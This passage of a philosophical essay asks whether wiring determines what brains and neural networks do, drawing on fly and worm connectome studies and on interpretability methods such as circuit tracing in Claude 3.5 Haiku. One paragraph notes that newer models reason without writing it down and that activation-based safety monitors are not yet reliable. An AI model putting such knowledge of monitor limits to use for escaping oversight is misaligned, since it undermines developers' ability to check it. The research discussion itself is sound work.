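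Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from Saul Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not using it to refer to the emperor, because inheriting a name's reference requires intending to use it as others do. This is a good reply, but it does not show that language models lack such intentions. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, speakers need not think consciously about conventions, and an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Whether a model has such intentions therefore depends on its internal states, and its training task does not settle the question. Similarly, evolution favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, yet people have intentions about other things, such as train journeys. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers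 to an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but this is true only of the initial vector, which the model then adjusts to fit the surrounding words.

The last example comes closest to Newman's problem. In it, a community speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its members produced exactly the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would plausibly end up with the same weights. Such a community is hard to imagine, because what people write depends partly on what the world is like. If "bat" meant "briefcase", people would not write that bats sleep in caves. For the texts to match, either the meanings would have to change together, as in the exchange of Tom and the Eiffel Tower, or the community would have to live in a world with the same structure as ours but different things in it.

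If such a community is possible, internal relations alone cannot determine what a model's words refer to. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a model could learn reference from the pattern of text alone, but not for Mandelkern and Linzen. They would expect the two models to refer to different things despite having the same weights, just as Putnam's doubles do when they say "water".

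## What a brain's wiring diagram predicts

The relations inside a head might determine what a brain does, even if they cannot settle what a thought refers to. To test this, neuroscientists map a brain's connections and see how much of its activity they can predict from the map. The map, called a connectome, records the neurons and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice.

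In his talk *I am my connectome* (2010), the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung suggested that a person's memories, and perhaps their personality and intellect, are stored in the connections between their neurons. According to a transcript on Digitalcast, he presented this as a hypothesis that no one yet had the technology to test. In a later interview, Eyewire's *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, he proposed that a brain's activity encodes its present experience while its more stable connections encode its past, a distinction much like Hayek's between model and map. Bird song could provide a test, because if Seung is right, the connections in one area of a bird's brain should reveal how the neurons there become active when the bird recalls its song.

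Reading a memory from a connectome remains a distant goal. For *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks (December 2025) asked five experts about the hurdles. Most research so far has addressed the easier question of whether the wiring predicts how signals travel and what individual neurons respond to. For example, in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the fly's wiring that six cell types help the fly see shapes, probably by responding to the orientation of edges. Physiologists can check this by recording from the cells.

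### The same lines, a different lamp

The staircase network shows why wiring might not be enough to predict what a network does. Suppose we raise the lower hidden unit's threshold from 1 to 1.5 without changing any connection or weight. With both switches up, the upper unit's activation is still 2 but the lower one's falls to 0.5, so the output is 2 − (2 × 0.5) = 1. The lamp now stays on when both switches are up, so the network detects that at least one switch is up instead of exactly one. A diagram of the connections and their weights would be the same in both cases.

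Connectomes have similar gaps. The images used to map them show which neurons connect and by how many synapses. Researchers can also use the images to predict which chemical a neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. But the images do not show how easily each neuron fires, how quickly it responds, or how strong a single synapse is.

### A fly brain with interchangeable neurons

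One way to deal with these gaps is to assume they hardly matter. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and gave them all the same properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires when it reaches −45 millivolts, and then returns to rest. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses, and this effect soon fades. The team took these values from earlier research and chose only one number themselves, the strength of a single synapse. The simulated neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit, so the model is close to Hayek's nervous system, in which an impulse matters only because of its position.

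When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps it extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

The team then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, both in the simulation and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and 10 of these did make flies extend the proboscis, as did 4 of the other 95. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were right. This figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, and predicting "no effect" for all 106 would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding these 106 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%.

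A more impressive result concerns two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this, even though the direct connections alone suggest that both groups would activate it. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's effect, but no one has yet checked this in a fly. The effect of a connection therefore depends on the connections around it, as holists would expect.

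The model's neurons are all silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. This may be why the model missed a type of neuron that seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a type called Usnea, which probably works by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can travel beyond the synapse. When Shiu and colleagues suppressed a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

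### Up or down?

A fly detects motion by comparing what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago, so each neuron's response speed matters. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's motion-detecting pathways with a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The team took the connections from the connectome and left properties such as response speed to be learned. This left 734 unknown parameters instead of more than a million. The team found values for them by training the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies.

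They trained 50 networks this way and compared the best ones with the results of 26 earlier studies. Physiologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the networks' typical prediction was right for all 32.

In real flies, a type of cell called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the trained networks, but in others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it responded to no direction in particular. The networks in which T4c responded to upward motion had an average error of 5.297 on the motion task, and those in which it responded to downward motion had 5.316. So networks with the same wiring can perform the task about equally well even when the same cell type responds to opposite directions.

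This shows how much one cell's role depends on the others. In the networks in which T4c preferred the wrong direction, two types of cell that inhibit it had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. If we keep only the networks in which T4c prefers upward motion, these two types also have the correct preferences.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tried treating all excitatory cell types as one type and all inhibitory cell types as another, as Shiu and colleagues had in effect done. The predictions became about as poor as those of networks with random properties. This simplification may be good enough for modeling a feeding reflex but not for modeling a computation that depends on timing.

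### Does the real wiring win?

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) put a model of this kind into a simulated body. Its connectome has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs. The model kept the parameters from Shiu and colleagues' model and added two fixed rules. One makes the sensory neurons fire in response to odours and approaching objects, and the other turns the firing of the leg motor neurons into leg movement.

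The simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources among walls in nine arenas, and it reached 95% of them. Randomly rewiring the network, while keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, cut this to 18%. Replaying the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off cut it to 2%. The behaviour therefore depended on both the wiring and feedback from the outside world, since each movement changed what the fly sensed next.

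Before putting the network in a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and only seven met every criterion. The pathway for the escape jump failed at its last step because the diagram omits electrical junctions between two of its neurons, but it worked once the team added a connection by hand. Odours activated 68% of the cells in a region where they activate only 5 to 10% in a real fly. To bring this into a realistic range, the team had to cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. Two cells that inhibit this region in a living fly excited it in the model because the method for identifying chemical transmitters had misidentified theirs.

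Comparisons between real and shuffled wiring can also be unfair. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that modellers often adjust the unknown properties of neurons until the real wiring works, then use the same properties for the shuffled version. Liu tested this in a model of the region where flies learn about odours. Part of the real wiring gave accuracy 0.09 higher than a shuffled version did, even when Liu adjusted the properties separately for each. But its accuracy was 0.09 lower than the shuffled version's when Liu allowed only properties that fit physiological data. With the mix of active cells that imaging studies suggest, the model could not learn at all with the real wiring, which Liu attributes to a fault in the model rather than the fly. Other findings held up in every comparison, including that the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing needed its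 real layout.

Minnick and colleagues used the same parameters for both wirings, so Liu's warning applies to their result to some extent. But they had not adjusted those parameters for navigation, and the gap between 95% and 18% is large. It would still be worth testing whether the rewired network does better with its own parameters.

The real wiring is not the best possible either. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared it with randomised versions on a shape-recognition task. The real wiring did better than versions with the same total wiring length and mix of short and long connections, but worse than versions without these limits. Some of a brain's wiring may therefore reflect a need to limit long connections instead of what the brain computes.

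Research on mammals is less advanced. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), networks constrained by data from nearly 12,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex did better on decision tasks than networks without those constraints. This suggests that the wiring is useful, but not that it predicts what the mouse's own neurons do.

### Signals that bypass the wires

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986. If wiring is enough to predict activity in any animal, one might expect it to be enough in this worm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by activating neurons one at a time with light while recording from the other neurons in the worm's head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about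 two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

They found a reliable signal in 1,310 pairs of neurons. Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other, but many directly connected pairs showed no effect. The team also simulated how signals should spread along every path in the wiring diagram, but overall the simulation predicted the size of the responses worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Choosing the best strength and sign for each connection improved the fit, but it remained poor.

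Part of the explanation is that some signals travel outside the wiring. A neuron called RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections. Yet when the team activated it, many neurons responded, including three types that the wiring predicted would not. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. In mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release, the three types responded weakly or not at all. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second.

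These worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made them sluggish, so the results might differ in healthy worms. Chemicals also spread more easily through a tiny worm than through a large brain. The mutants still matched the wiring diagram poorly, so the diagram must be missing more than neuropeptides.

### Twenty million stomach circuits

Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit in which three groups of neurons fire in turn, producing a rhythm that moves part of the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with three neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six strengths for each connection, including zero, and five or six versions of each neuron. This gave 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

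Of these, 452,516 produced a rhythm within the range the team had recorded from 99 lobsters. The successful circuits included every combination of neurons, and the strengths of nearly all their connections varied across the whole range tested. Functionalists can cite this result as a detailed example of different mechanisms filling the same role.

The reverse also happened. Circuits with identical connection strengths but different neurons could produce very different rhythms. In some, two of the neurons fell silent, and in others the neurons fired in the wrong order. Their connections matched in every respect that a connectome could record, so the different rhythms came entirely from the cells.

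*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) examined 100 models of this circuit that produced similar rhythms. Changes to the connections disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties did. This counts against the view that connections always matter most, although the evidence concerns one very small circuit whose neurons can generate rhythms by themselves.

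Two circuits with the same rhythm may also differ in ways that appear only when something disturbs them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) notes that injecting current into a circuit can reveal such differences. So whether the two circuits have the same causal role depends on whether that role includes what they would do under unusual conditions. Block's machine table suggests that it should, since the table lists what the machine would do with every input, not just those it receives.

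### When a few recordings are enough

If wiring alone leaves several possibilities open, recording some of the neurons may rule out all but one. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stands for the brain, and a "student" network has the same connections but does not start with the teacher's other properties, such as how strongly each unit responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's units, then checked whether it also predicted the rest.

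It did this much better than chance, including in networks based on two real circuits from flies. Students without the teacher's wiring failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, rather than on the network's size. If the activity of a thousand neurons is always a combination of the same three patterns, a handful of recordings may be enough.

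This makes a connectome much more useful than the worm results suggest, as long as researchers can also record from the living animal. But the student and the teacher were the same kind of network, and the connectome included every route by which their units could affect each other. In a worm, some signals would travel by routes that the diagram doesn't include.

### Which relations does the map leave out?

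A wiring map shows which neurons connect to which. A brain's full causal structure also includes how strongly each neuron affects the others, how quickly, and under what conditions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) calls a map of these causal effects an "effectome". An effectome can look quite different from a wiring map. In the paper's model of the fly's brain, activity tends to stay within small groups of neurons, and the groups have little effect on one another, even though short paths join almost any two neurons and could quickly spread activity through the whole brain.

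The relational view is about causal structure, which includes more than wiring. When RID releases a neuropeptide that acts on another neuron, the two cells are related just as they would be if a synapse joined them. So the worm experiments don't refute the relational view, but they do count against Seung's slogan, at least if a connectome includes only the wiring.

But they also show that the properties of the parts help determine the relations between them. A neuron responds to RID because it has the right receptors, and it would still have them if RID did not exist. Defenders of the relational view can reply that receptors, like a unit's activation rule, matter only because of how they make the neuron respond to others. Philosophers test this idea by imagining artificial replacements for neurons.

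This reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test. If every influence counts as a relation, defenders can count whatever biologists discover about the chemistry of neurons as another relation, and no experiment on a brain could count against the view. Defenders would have to say in advance which influences matter. They might, for example, include neuropeptides that act within a second but exclude a hormone that slowly makes the whole brain more excitable. Block had to set a similar limit when he excluded happy thoughts' effect on the immune system from what those thoughts mean.

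### Do neurons interpret their inputs?

Some neuroscientists draw a stronger conclusion from the fact that a signal's effect depends on the cell that receives it. In The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, Peter Tse and Kevin Mitchell reject the picture of neurons as falling dominoes. A neuron fires only if its inputs meet certain criteria, which depend on its synaptic strengths, its threshold and other conditions. Mitchell concludes that the receiving neuron is "actively interpreting" its inputs. Input patterns that differ in detail can have the same effect on it, and he equates a pattern's meaning with its effects in the system. This is very close to Hayek's idea that the brain sorts impulses by what they set off.

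The same signal can therefore change its meaning. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts a reward will approach when it hears the tone. If the tone later predicts punishment, the animal learns to keep away. The tone may still produce the same activity in the animal's auditory cortex, but other parts of the brain now respond to that activity differently.

The philosopher Aliya Rumana objects to calling these criteria causes. In Rumana's view, they explain what a neuron could do, while the signals that arrive explain what it actually does. Rumana also thinks neuroscientists already study both, since they usually first find out which cells trigger a behaviour and then ask how the cells' structure gives them this effect. This seems right about how neuroscientists work, but Mitchell's claim about meaning doesn't depend on whether we call the criteria causes.

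The word "interpreting" is a bigger problem. The lower hidden unit in the staircase network also has a criterion (it comes on only when both switches are up), but few people would say it interprets the switches. Mitchell adds that meaning is grounded in the history of the organism and its species. This history would distinguish a brain from the staircase network, but grounding meaning in it is hard to reconcile with his claim that a pattern's meaning just is its effects, because two brains with different histories could have the same criteria.

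Even in the modest sense of responding selectively, interpretation is not entirely a matter of wiring, because it also depends on each neuron's threshold.

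## How circuits explain what a neural network does

Neuroscientists who work from a wiring diagram have to estimate each cell's threshold and response speed. Researchers who study an artificial network can look up its values, because every weight, threshold and activation is a number stored on a computer. They can also change any of these numbers and run the network again. But it is hard to understand what billions of numbers do together. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Its researchers look for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that jointly carry out one computation.

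### Windows above, wheels below

In 2020, many researchers regarded neural networks as black boxes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed examining single neurons and even single weights, much as early microscope users examined cells. It presented three claims as speculative: the basic units of a network are features, such as a curve or a floppy ear; weights connect these features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal.

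One example is a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It receives input from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each input has a small grid of weights instead of a single weight, because it matters where in the picture something appears. Windows excite the car neuron near the top of the area it covers and inhibit it near the bottom. Wheels do the opposite, and car bodies excite the neuron mainly in the lower part.

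A simplified version leaves out the body and has only two positions. A window adds 1 at the top and subtracts 1 at the bottom, a wheel does the reverse, and the neuron has a threshold of 1.

| Top | Bottom | Total | Activation after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Wheel | 2 | 1 |
| Wheel | Window | −2 | 0 |
| Nothing | Wheel | 1 | 0 |

We can read these weights as an explanation of how the network recognises a car, which is by detecting windows above wheels. If this explanation is right, an upside-down car should not activate the neuron, and reversing the sign of every weight should turn it into a detector of upside-down cars. Olah and colleagues thought claims about circuits were easy to test, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

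However, the weights explain this only if we already know that one input detects windows and the other wheels. Without those labels, we can tell only that the neuron responds to one thing positioned above another. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, four of which relied on images. The team generated pictures that strongly activated the neurons, examined photographs that did the same, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures to see when one neuron stopped responding and the next started.

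The other three arguments relied on connections. The incoming weights combine simpler curve detectors that lie along the larger curve like tangents. The outgoing weights lead to neurons that detect circles and spirals. When the team set weights by hand to follow the same procedure, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. In these arguments, the relational view serves as a research method, because the team identified a neuron by what activates it and what it activates, as functionalists identify pain. But the labels depend on pictures, which come from outside the network.

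The circuit becomes harder to interpret in the next layer of InceptionV1, where the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. If two connected neurons each detect five features, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. Many researchers concluded that they needed better units of analysis than neurons.

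### How to trace a circuit

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described a method for finding circuits in language models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process it. The team trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons. This network has far more units than the original has neurons, but training penalises it for using many at once, so each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing. The team calls these units features. Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it.

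The imitation is rough. For a small model with 18 layers, the best version predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original in about half of the cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original had predicted with high confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output on that prompt, although it may reach it in a different way.

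The next step is to calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one:

*effect of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B*

When both switches in the staircase network are up, the upper hidden unit has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, so its effect on the lamp is 2. The lower unit has an activation of 1 and a weight of −2, so its effect is −2. The two effects add up to 0, so the lamp stays off. With only one switch up, the upper unit's effect is 1 and the lower unit has none, because it is inactive.

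Ameisen and colleagues call a diagram of these effects an attribution graph. Each graph explains the response to one input. In the staircase network, the graph for one raised switch would leave out the lower unit, even though the lamp needs that unit to work correctly when both switches are up. The researchers can also study the imitation's weights directly, which would cover every prompt. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but such weights are often harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with one another.

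Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program prunes the features and connections that contribute least to the output. Typically, a tenth of the features remain, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by only 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers sort the features by hand into groups with related meanings.

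Finally, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the staircase network, this would mean turning off the lower unit while both switches are up, which raises the output from 0 to 2. Without such a test, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the imitation.

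### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. When given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

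In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that the team labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas features then activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the intermediate step through Texas and the shortcut at the same time.

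The team tested this by suppressing one group at a time, with the labels and groups fixed beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In a second, more specific test, the researchers gave the model the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. They made similar substitutions with places that are not American states, but had to activate some of those features more strongly to change the answer. They suggested that such features may fit less naturally into this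 circuit.

The substitution is better evidence than the suppression, because many kinds of damage might prevent a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento". It also provides the kind of evidence missing from the debate about whether language models have conceptual roles, because changing the internal state for the premise changed the conclusion to match.

There are still reasons for caution. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by pushing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, not just to zero, and this may put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. The way the team intervened also guaranteed that some of the measured effects on other features would agree with the graph, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

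### Three prompts out of four

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and acknowledged that even these covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a summary of the research, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

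Some of the failures come from the method's design. It copies the attention patterns from the original model, so it can trace what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The team suspects that its main effect was on the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Error nodes cause a similar problem, because researchers can measure their effects but cannot interpret the nodes themselves.

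Labels can mislead too. One feature in the "Texas" group normally responds to texts about law and government in Texas. That subject had little to do with the feature's role in naming the capital, but it might matter in another prompt. A feature's label describes its usual inputs, but its contribution to a particular answer depends on what else is active. Hayek held a similar view of nerve impulses.

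The groups also make the mechanism look simpler than it is. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they studied, and concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model faithfully. The substitution shows that the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin is real, but it is one part of a much larger process.

### Taking the weights apart

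Attribution graphs get their units from recordings of a model's activations, as do sparse autoencoders, a related tool that rewrites activations in terms of a larger set of features. Critics of this approach doubt that the features are really parts of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when researchers replace the activations at one point with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. With the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires reconstructions at several points, which could increase the loss. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but replied that such comparisons are hard to calculate accurately.

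Even with a perfect reconstruction, a feature found in a model's activations might reflect a pattern in the data that the model never uses, because activations depend on the inputs as well as the network.

The alternative is to divide up the weights themselves. The network that stored the smells of a rose and a steak shows how this could work. No single weight belonged to one memory, but the whole set of weights is the sum of two simpler sets:

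| | Weights to first output | Weights to second output | Response to the rose (1, 1) | Response to the steak (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Second piece | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Whole network | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Removing the second piece erases the memory of the steak's smell but not the rose's. So each memory does have its own part, spread over all four weights.

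In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed a way to find such pieces automatically. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each piece should be as simple as possible. They tried the method on small networks whose workings they already knew.

One advantage of this approach is that the pieces are parts of the network instead of an imitation. Another is that they leave no error nodes, because together they make up the original weights. The approach also fits the connectionist idea that a network's knowledge lies in its weights.

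But the weights alone don't determine the pieces. The same network is also the sum of a piece that uses only the first input, with weights of 2 and 2 to the two outputs, and a piece that uses only the second, with weights of 1 and −1. The network uses both of these pieces to process either the rose or the steak, so the division into memories is simpler for those two inputs. If the network received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), dividing it by input would be simpler. Researchers who decompose weights therefore have to decide which inputs matter.

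### What counts as a part?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. If the network is split incorrectly, the later steps may produce a neat account of parts it doesn't have.

The staircase network shows why it can be hard to tell. Its two hidden units seem to be the obvious parts. The upper one counts the switches that are up and the lower one detects that both are. But we could also treat the difference between their activations as a part:

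| Switches up | Upper unit | Lower unit | Upper minus lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The upper unit minus the lower is 1 whenever at least one switch is up. The lamp's formula, the upper unit minus twice the lower, equals this difference minus the lower unit. We can describe the network as counting the switches that are up and subtracting 2 if both are, or as checking that at least one is up but not both. Any change to the hidden activations can be expressed in either description, and both predict the same effect on the lamp, so experiments that make such changes can't show which description is right.

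There are other grounds for choosing between the two descriptions. The network applies its activation rule to each hidden unit separately and never computes the difference as a separate quantity, which favours the first description, but the second is easier to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In*, now favours a network's own neurons over extracted features.

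*Zoom In* allowed both kinds of part, since its features could be single neurons or combinations of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the choice as a problem philosophers can help with. Philosophers of biology such as Carl Craver hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. An engineer explaining why a car moves and one explaining why it rattles will divide it into different parts, and neither is mistaken. If networks are similar, the best parts for explaining an answer about Texas might not be the best parts for explaining how the model learned geography.

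In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, and that an explanation can fit a model in a well-defined sense. They also require explanations to be causal and open to refutation. These requirements rule out many explanations, but they allow both descriptions of the staircase network.

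Different methods seem to find different parts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that teams mapping the features of the same model reported different results. In the online discussion *What is a circuit?*, one researcher expected the choice of method to affect which features people find, but knew of no study that had compared the circuits that different methods find. If quite different methods led to the same route from Dallas to Austin, the route would be less likely to be a product of the method.

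The word "circuit" has the same difficulty. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) begins with the idea that circuits compete during training as organisms do under natural selection, so that those which reduce the network's errors survive. The predictions turned out to depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious definitions seemed inconsistent with one another. The essay concludes that researchers first need "a clearer ontology of computation", an account of what computations consist of. It tentatively suggests looking for the things that training preserves or removes together, and calling those circuits.

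That proposal is attractive because training, rather than the researcher, would determine a circuit's boundaries. But it would also make a circuit's identity depend on its history. Two networks with the same weights could contain different circuits if training had produced those weights in different ways, which is hard to accept if circuits are supposed to explain what a network does now.

The choice of parts is still not arbitrary. Most ways of dividing up a network would be useless, because changing the parts would have no predictable effect. The Texas features passed a test that most combinations of neurons would fail. But the test shows only that they are good parts for explaining one answer, and other good parts may exist.

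### Giving up on a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

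The difficulty of a complete account was only part of Anthropic's reason. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers more urgently need ways to look inside them. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

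At least one of these tools still depends on relations, although it may seem to study activations alone. The Jacobian lens identifies the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. It uses Jacobians, tables of how much each later number would change if an earlier one changed slightly, averaged over many positions in texts. It therefore interprets an activation by its typical effects, as Hayek characterised an impulse by the others it tends to set off. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A tool like this can detect that a model is representing Texas without tracing every connection that produced the representation.

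AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that people may be unable to grasp a complete account of a model, because no short description can capture something that takes up a terabyte. This is plausible, but a model could still consist entirely of connections even if no one could summarise their combined effect, as Hayek expected of the brain. This limit on human understanding is therefore not evidence against the relational view, although it does reduce how much evidence circuits can provide for it.

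### Part of a mechanism or part of a mind

Craver proposed a test for whether something is part of a mechanism: changing the part should change what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. The Texas features meet both conditions. Exchanging them for California features changes the answer to "Sacramento", and replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the question leads the model to activate California features instead. Oxygen is a much weaker candidate for a part of human memory, because cutting it off prevents recall, but recalling one city instead of another makes no corresponding difference to the oxygen supply.

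Some philosophers doubt that the test can establish constitution, because no one can change what a whole does without also changing some of its parts. Even if they are wrong, the test shows only that the Texas features are part of the mechanism that answers the question. It would take a further argument to show that this mechanism is a thought about Texas.

The experiment supports part of that argument. According to conceptual role semantics, an internal state can mean Texas because of what leads to it and what follows from it, and these features have a small part of the right role. A fuller test would cover many other inferences, such as those about Texas's neighbours, history and laws. But the example of English* suggests that even if the features had the complete role, we could not tell from it whether they refer to the real Texas.

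Circuits can, however, reveal differences between systems that behave alike. Suppose a second model has only the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. It gives the same answer as Haiku, but it has no intermediate state that stands for Texas, so researchers could not swap Texas for California. A behaviourist would have to find other questions that the two models answer differently, while a functionalist who counts inner roles can already use an attribution graph to support the claim that they reach this answer through different states.

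Yet circuit explanations work just as well for systems without minds, such as the staircase network, so successfully explaining behaviour is not enough to show that a mind consists of its connections. We would also need a theory of which patterns of connections amount to thinking, and a reason to believe that nothing else about the parts matters.

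## Whether single neurons have meanings of their own

Researchers who trace circuits in language models usually begin by replacing the model's neurons with features, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In October and November 2026, three studies challenged this practice by reporting that most neurons in recent language models have short and fairly accurate descriptions. The studies inferred what a neuron means from what activates it and how it affects the rest of the model, so their results don't show that neurons have meanings independent of their connections.

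### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it has several meanings. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, the image network that Olah and colleagues studied. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

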